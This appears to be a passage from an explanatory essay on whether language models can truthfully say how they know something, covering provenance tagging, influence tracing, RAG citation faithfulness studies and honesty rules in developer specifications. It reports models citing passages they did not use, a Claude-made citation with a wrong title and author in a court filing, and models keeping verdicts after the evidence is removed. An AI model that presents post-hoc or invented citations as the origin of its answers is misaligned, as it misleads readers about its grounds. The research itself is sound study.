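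Four tokens is also an optimistic estimate, because it allows one each for an opening marker, a speaker, a type of evidence and a closing marker, and most names take more than one token. A code such as "speaker 2" would be shorter, but the model couldn't connect Ruiz's claims in different articles to learn how often she is right.

Even this short paragraph doesn't fit the scheme neatly. In the sentence about Ruiz, the reporter claims that she inspected the bridge, and Ruiz makes a claim about the cables. In the sentence about rust, the reporter describes a memo that describes a warning. A tag that names only the contractor hides the possibility that the memo misreported the warning. Recording the whole chain would need a longer tag, with grounds for each step. A Tuyuca speaker choosing a verb ending knows their own grounds, but someone who tags an English article later often has to write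 "not stated".

Nobody could tag a training collection by hand, so a model would have to do it. Gao and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to write a short topic label for each document, which took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Tagging claims would require the model to read and write more than it did for topic labels. But developers could reuse the tags to train larger models, so they wouldn't have to repeat the work for each one.

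Automatic tags would also contain mistakes. In the test on news articles, the best model identified the stated grounds for using a source only 56% of the time. If a better tagger were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, a document with 25 tags would have 2.5 wrong ones on average, and only about 7% of such documents would have no errors.

Random tagging mistakes may do limited harm, since models in the tag experiments learned to discount a source even when its tag was an imperfect guide. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. A tagger that often missed phrases like "residents say" would teach the model to treat rumours as the reporter's own claims, and the rest of the data might not reveal the pattern.

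Much of the web is also anonymous. An address identifies a forum but not the user who wrote a post, and few sources appear often enough to build up a track record. In Gao and colleagues' data, the most common 2% of domains supplied 65% of the documents, and each of the others supplied roughly 100 or fewer. For text like this, a tag could mark the claim as a report from an unnamed person, which is about as much as a Quechua speaker conveys with *-si*.

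Where developers put the tags would depend on what they want the model to do. The results on document labels suggest that a tag before a claim could help the model interpret it, while a tag after the claim would give the model practice at naming the speaker. Developers would also need some untagged text so that the model could handle ordinary prompts, but too much of it at the end of training might teach the model to stop producing tags.

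The repeated identifiers used by Khalifa and colleagues come closest to this design, but they don't record who made a claim or on what grounds. As a first test, researchers could tag a small collection of news articles by hand, train one model on the tagged text and another on the same text without tags, and ask both models who made each claim and whether it is true.

### Tracing an answer afterwards

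Developers could leave the training data unmarked and look for an answer's source later. Influence functions estimate how much each training passage contributed to an answer. If *q* and *d* are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on a passage, adding the passage to the training data changes the loss on the answer by approximately

−*q* · H⁻¹*d*.

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradients change with the weights. A large model's Hessian has too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it.

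*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called TrackStar and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. For 5,415 facts, the paper compared TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages with the top ten from a standard keyword search.

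They measured support by checking whether any of the ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much more probable the right answer became.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

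Keyword search was better at finding passages that supported the answer, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that influenced it. An automatic classifier judged support, and 13% of the passages it accepted didn't state the claim. But the Wikipedia sentences that the dataset listed as stating each fact also had less influence than the sentences TrackStar chose.

One reason is that a model can reach an answer without recalling a statement of it. When the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. In another case, a passage saying that a man was born in Amsterdam influenced the answer that his native language was Dutch. A different mismatch occurs when a model has already learned a fact from many documents. One more statement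 of the fact then changes the model very little, so the documents that taught it the fact may no longer rank highly.

Some of the top passages were noise. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, TrackStar ranked a description of a comedy podcast first. Influence and support overlapped more with larger models and longer training, but Chang and colleagues still found a clear gap in their largest model.

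*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It looks for word-for-word matches between an answer and the 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. It keeps the matches made up of the least common words, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. A sorted index of the training data lets it process a typical answer in about 4.5 seconds.

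A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A page that debunks a myth can match an answer that repeats the myth, so users have to read the surrounding text to see whether the author endorses the claim.

Exact matching can also miss a source when the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke up the matching text, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

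## Can a model say truthfully how it knows something?

In simple tests, models can usually report whether an answer came from a supplied document or from memory. The citations in their ordinary answers are less dependable, because a model can answer from memory and then cite a page it didn't use.

### Grounds for an answer

A careful speaker would mark each of a model's possible grounds differently.

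| What the answer rests on | How a careful speaker would mark it | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | As a report with a named source: "your letter states that" | The letter may not show how its writer knew |
| A page found by a search | As a report with a named source: "according to the council's website" | The page may have had no effect on the answer |
| Recall from training | As a report without a source: "I have read that" | This covers almost everything the model has learned, from chemistry to gossip |
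| Inference | As an inference: "so it must be" | The premises may themselves be hearsay |
| Nothing | As a guess | The sentence can look like any other |

Evidential categories fit recall worst, because a model trained on text has not observed the things it describes. In Tuyuca, it would have to put the Secondhand ending on nearly everything it recalled, so the ending would no longer separate established facts from rumours.

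Cuzco Quechua has a more useful rule, because *-mi* requires only that the speaker have the best possible grounds for that kind of fact. By that standard, a model could state plainly that there are elephants in Africa and keep "I have read that" for claims whose only sources are a few doubtful pages. It would need to judge how well supported each claim is, but models were only moderately good at rating the reliability of news sites.

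Some of a model's answers have better grounds than hearsay. A model can work out 17 × 24 for itself, and a coding agent that runs a program and reads the output has something close to first-hand evidence of what the program did.

### "According to this document"

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard for checking claims against documents, called "attributable to identified sources". The system has to supply a passage P along with its sentence *s*. The sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would accept, with a chosen level of confidence,

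"According to P, *s*."

The reader has to understand *s* first. If a chatbot writes "he was 25 years old", the reader uses the earlier conversation to work out the full claim, perhaps that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Suppose P gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). The claim then meets Rashkin and colleagues' standard, although P never mentions his age. A speaker of a language with evidentials might mark the claim as an inference, but the standard doesn't distinguish inferences from direct reports.

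The standard also doesn't require *s* to be true. A system that repeats a hoax and links to the hoaxer's website passes. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

A citation can also point to the right document but misname it. In 2025, Anthropic data scientist Olivia Chen submitted an expert report in a lawsuit brought by music publishers over the company's use of song lyrics to train Claude. *Lawyer admits ‘embarrassing’ mistake after Anthropic’s Claude made up a source* (Dyos, 2025) describes how Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer for Anthropic, asked Claude to format the report's citation of a real article. Claude gave the correct link, volume, page numbers and year, but the wrong title and author.

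Dukanovic's firm checked the citation by hand and missed the error. A lawyer for the publishers then accused Chen of citing an article that didn't exist. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Anthropic called the error an "honest citation mistake". The invented parts looked just like the correct ones, so a reader could only tell them apart by following the link.

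According to Dukanovic, the legal team had found the article as additional support for Chen's testimony. People often look for a source after they have reached a conclusion, and this is acceptable if they don't present the source as the reason for the conclusion.

### Citations added after the answer

Many chatbots search for relevant passages, put them in the prompt and cite them in the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls such a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the model to make it. Suppose a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then looks for a passage that agrees. Its citation is correct but unfaithful, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

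A model that picks passages to match an answer it already has may skip those that disagree, so five citations may be much weaker evidence than they look. It may also keep giving an old answer after someone updates the document it cites. A reader who only wants to check the claim may not care how the model chose a passage, since the passage supports the claim either way.

To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, pasted them into other passages, and asked the same questions again. When the phrase was in a passage from an unrelated search, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. When it was in a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited before, the model cited that passage 57% of the time. These percentages cover only the answers in which the original phrase reappeared, which were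 63% to 70% of all answers.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and counted every answer. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. On three question sets based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved this way, compared with 3% on a set based on web pages.

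Khan and Bhuyan also checked what happens without any planted words. This matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planting, 100% of these passages appeared in the answer's citations, because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. After planting, 79% to 90% appeared somewhere in the new answer's citations, but this figure can't be read as a rate of post-rationalization given that baseline. When the researchers counted only citations for the planted claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

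They also tested three search agents that other groups had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The reward did not depend on the source, so citing more faithfully would not have raised it.

A citation that moves shows that the model chose it partly by matching words. The answer didn't necessarily come from memory, because Qwen could have learned Ledger's name from the article about him and then cited the wrong passage.

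### Changing a date in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the passages it had received or from memory. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original.

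Among the classifiable claims, the share from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the largest tested (14 billion), and was 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

The rates depend on how far the false year was from the true one. For Qwen2.5 14B, the share of answers from memory was 8.5% when the false year was off by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it was off by 120 to 200. A sensible reader who had relied on the passage before would also reject a date that was two centuries out. The test therefore measures which source the model follows when the passage and its memory conflict, which seldom happens in ordinary use.

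About a quarter of Qwen2.5 14B's answers (140) gave the year in the passage, added the year the model recalled from training, and noted that the passage seemed wrong. These answers are more helpful than giving only one year because they show the reader what each source supports and that the two disagree. The three smallest models never answered this way.

Developers commonly check citations with a classifier that judges whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that the classifier's scores were no better than chance at distinguishing claims the model made from memory from those it based on the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with its answer.

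The argument is right for ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their result. The researchers had removed the original year from every passage, so no passage agreed with the claims the model made from memory. A good classifier should have detected the contradiction. The result therefore reflects a weakness in this classifier, and a better one might have caught these cases.

A more promising signal came from comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. It gave an average AUROC of 0.79, but mainly because it detected which numbers the model could already produce without the passages. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the right number without passages for 220 claims, but still followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

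### Removing the evidence

A fact-checking system should change its verdict when the evidence for it disappears. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave models a claim and a numbered list of sentences. The models had to answer "support", "refute" or "not enough information" and cite the sentences they relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, four times in all. If *a*₀ is the model's accuracy at the start and *aᵣ* its accuracy after *r* deletions, the share it keeps is

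*aᵣ* / *a*₀.

This should fall to zero, because a model without evidence should answer "not enough information". The table gives results for claims about Wikipedia articles. The last two rows show Llama after two kinds of further training.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
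| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama, ordinary finetuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama, also trained without the evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models without special training rely more on memory than on the evidence. The table only partly supports this. After one deletion, the article may still contain another sentence that supports the claim, so the last column is the better measure. In that column, Gemini and Qwen had withdrawn nearly all their verdicts, while Llama kept about a third of its accuracy.

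Ordinary finetuning made Llama more accurate but almost insensitive to the evidence. The training examples always included the evidence and never had "not enough information" as the answer, so Llama may have learned not to use that answer. It could then have stayed accurate by relying on memory or on clues in the wording of the claims.

For the last row, the researchers trained Llama on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it. Without the evidence, the right answer was "not enough information". This nearly eliminated the problem and also worked on scientific claims that weren't in the training data. But on climate claims, the model's initial accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary finetuning.

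Limiting a model to three possible answers also prevents it from being fully truthful. If it remembers that Queen formed in London but the article no longer mentions this, the best reply would be "the article doesn't say, but I recall that they did".

### Asking the model

Users can also ask a model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer that question. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then said whether the answer came from the context or from its own knowledge.

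The models were meant to answer "Tokyo" and "context" when the document stated that the capital was Tokyo, and "Paris" and "knowledge" when it was about Canada. In almost every condition, 92% to 100% of runs had both the expected answer and the expected report. The exception was OLMo 3 7B with irrelevant facts, at 81% to 82%, mostly because it refused to answer. The questions were easy, the documents were very short, and the prompt specified when to use the document, so models may make more mistakes with real search results.

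The researchers then looked for the basis of these reports. As a model processes text, it caches the numbers that attention uses. After a model had answered "Tokyo", the researchers replaced the cached document with an irrelevant one and asked for the source of the answer. The report never changed, although the model could quote the new document. The model therefore wasn't rereading the document to produce its report.

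Next, they paired runs with the same question and answer but different documents, one supporting "Paris" and the other irrelevant. They copied the cached numbers for the question and answer from one run to the other, without changing any words. In every case, the report changed to match the run the numbers came from. The models were therefore using information stored while answering.

This resembles human source monitoring, but Afendulev and colleagues can't tell whether the trace records that the document contained the answer or that the model used it. If the document states that Paris is the capital of France, the model outputs "context" as its source, though it might have answered "Paris" from memory anyway.

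Changing the cache along the same direction while the model was still answering often switched which source it used. When the researchers told the models to use the document but steered them towards memory, 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's switched. This links the trace to the choice of source, but *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) notes that steering this choice doesn't prove that an unedited model uses the same direction to make it.

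### Does a model assert anything?

"I found this on the council's website" is itself a claim, and a speaker who makes it should have grounds for it. Zheng and colleagues mention that philosophers disagree about whether a model can assert anything.

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that a model can't say truthfully how it knows something. On this view, using language means acting, and acting requires intentions, which models lack because they are mechanisms that serve other people's purposes. A model's false statement about a source would then be a product fault, like a wrong reading on a thermometer, rather than a lie. Any duty of honesty would fall on the developer, or on the person who passes the statement on.

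Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take the case for chatbot assertion more seriously, but think the objections have weight. They propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, based on how children learn to assert. Adults correct young children who say something false and expect them to take it back, even though the children don't yet fully understand what it means to vouch for a claim. If models are in a similar position, people can hold them to some of the standards for assertion, such as having evidence and withdrawing mistakes, without treating them as fully responsible.

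The dispute over whether a model asserts anything matters more for assigning blame than for measurement, because researchers can find out whether a page affected an answer without settling it. In the lyrics case, Claude wrote the citation, but Dukanovic took responsibility for it, which made the lawyers the principal in Goffman's terms.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have to write rules for honesty even while philosophers disagree. Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026 to describe the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, and it uses the document in training. That version applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, which Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the document classes playing devil's advocate or another character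 as "performative assertions". The same distinction separates Robin's own remarks from the line she reads from a worksheet.

Claude may role-play a persona with another name, but it shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Under the constitution, Claude's reasoning should also reflect what actually drives its behaviour. By that standard, its citations would have to be faithful as well as correct.

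OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganized the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency as one of these values, which means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

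Being truthful about how a model got its answer is a stricter standard than Rashkin and colleagues' test. A citation found after the model has its answer can pass that test, but it misleads the reader if the model presents the page as the answer's origin. A model could write "the council's website confirms this" for a page it found afterwards, and use "I got this from the council's website" only for a page it drew on. To choose correctly, it would need a trace that records which source it used, and Afendulev and colleagues haven't shown that the trace they found does this.
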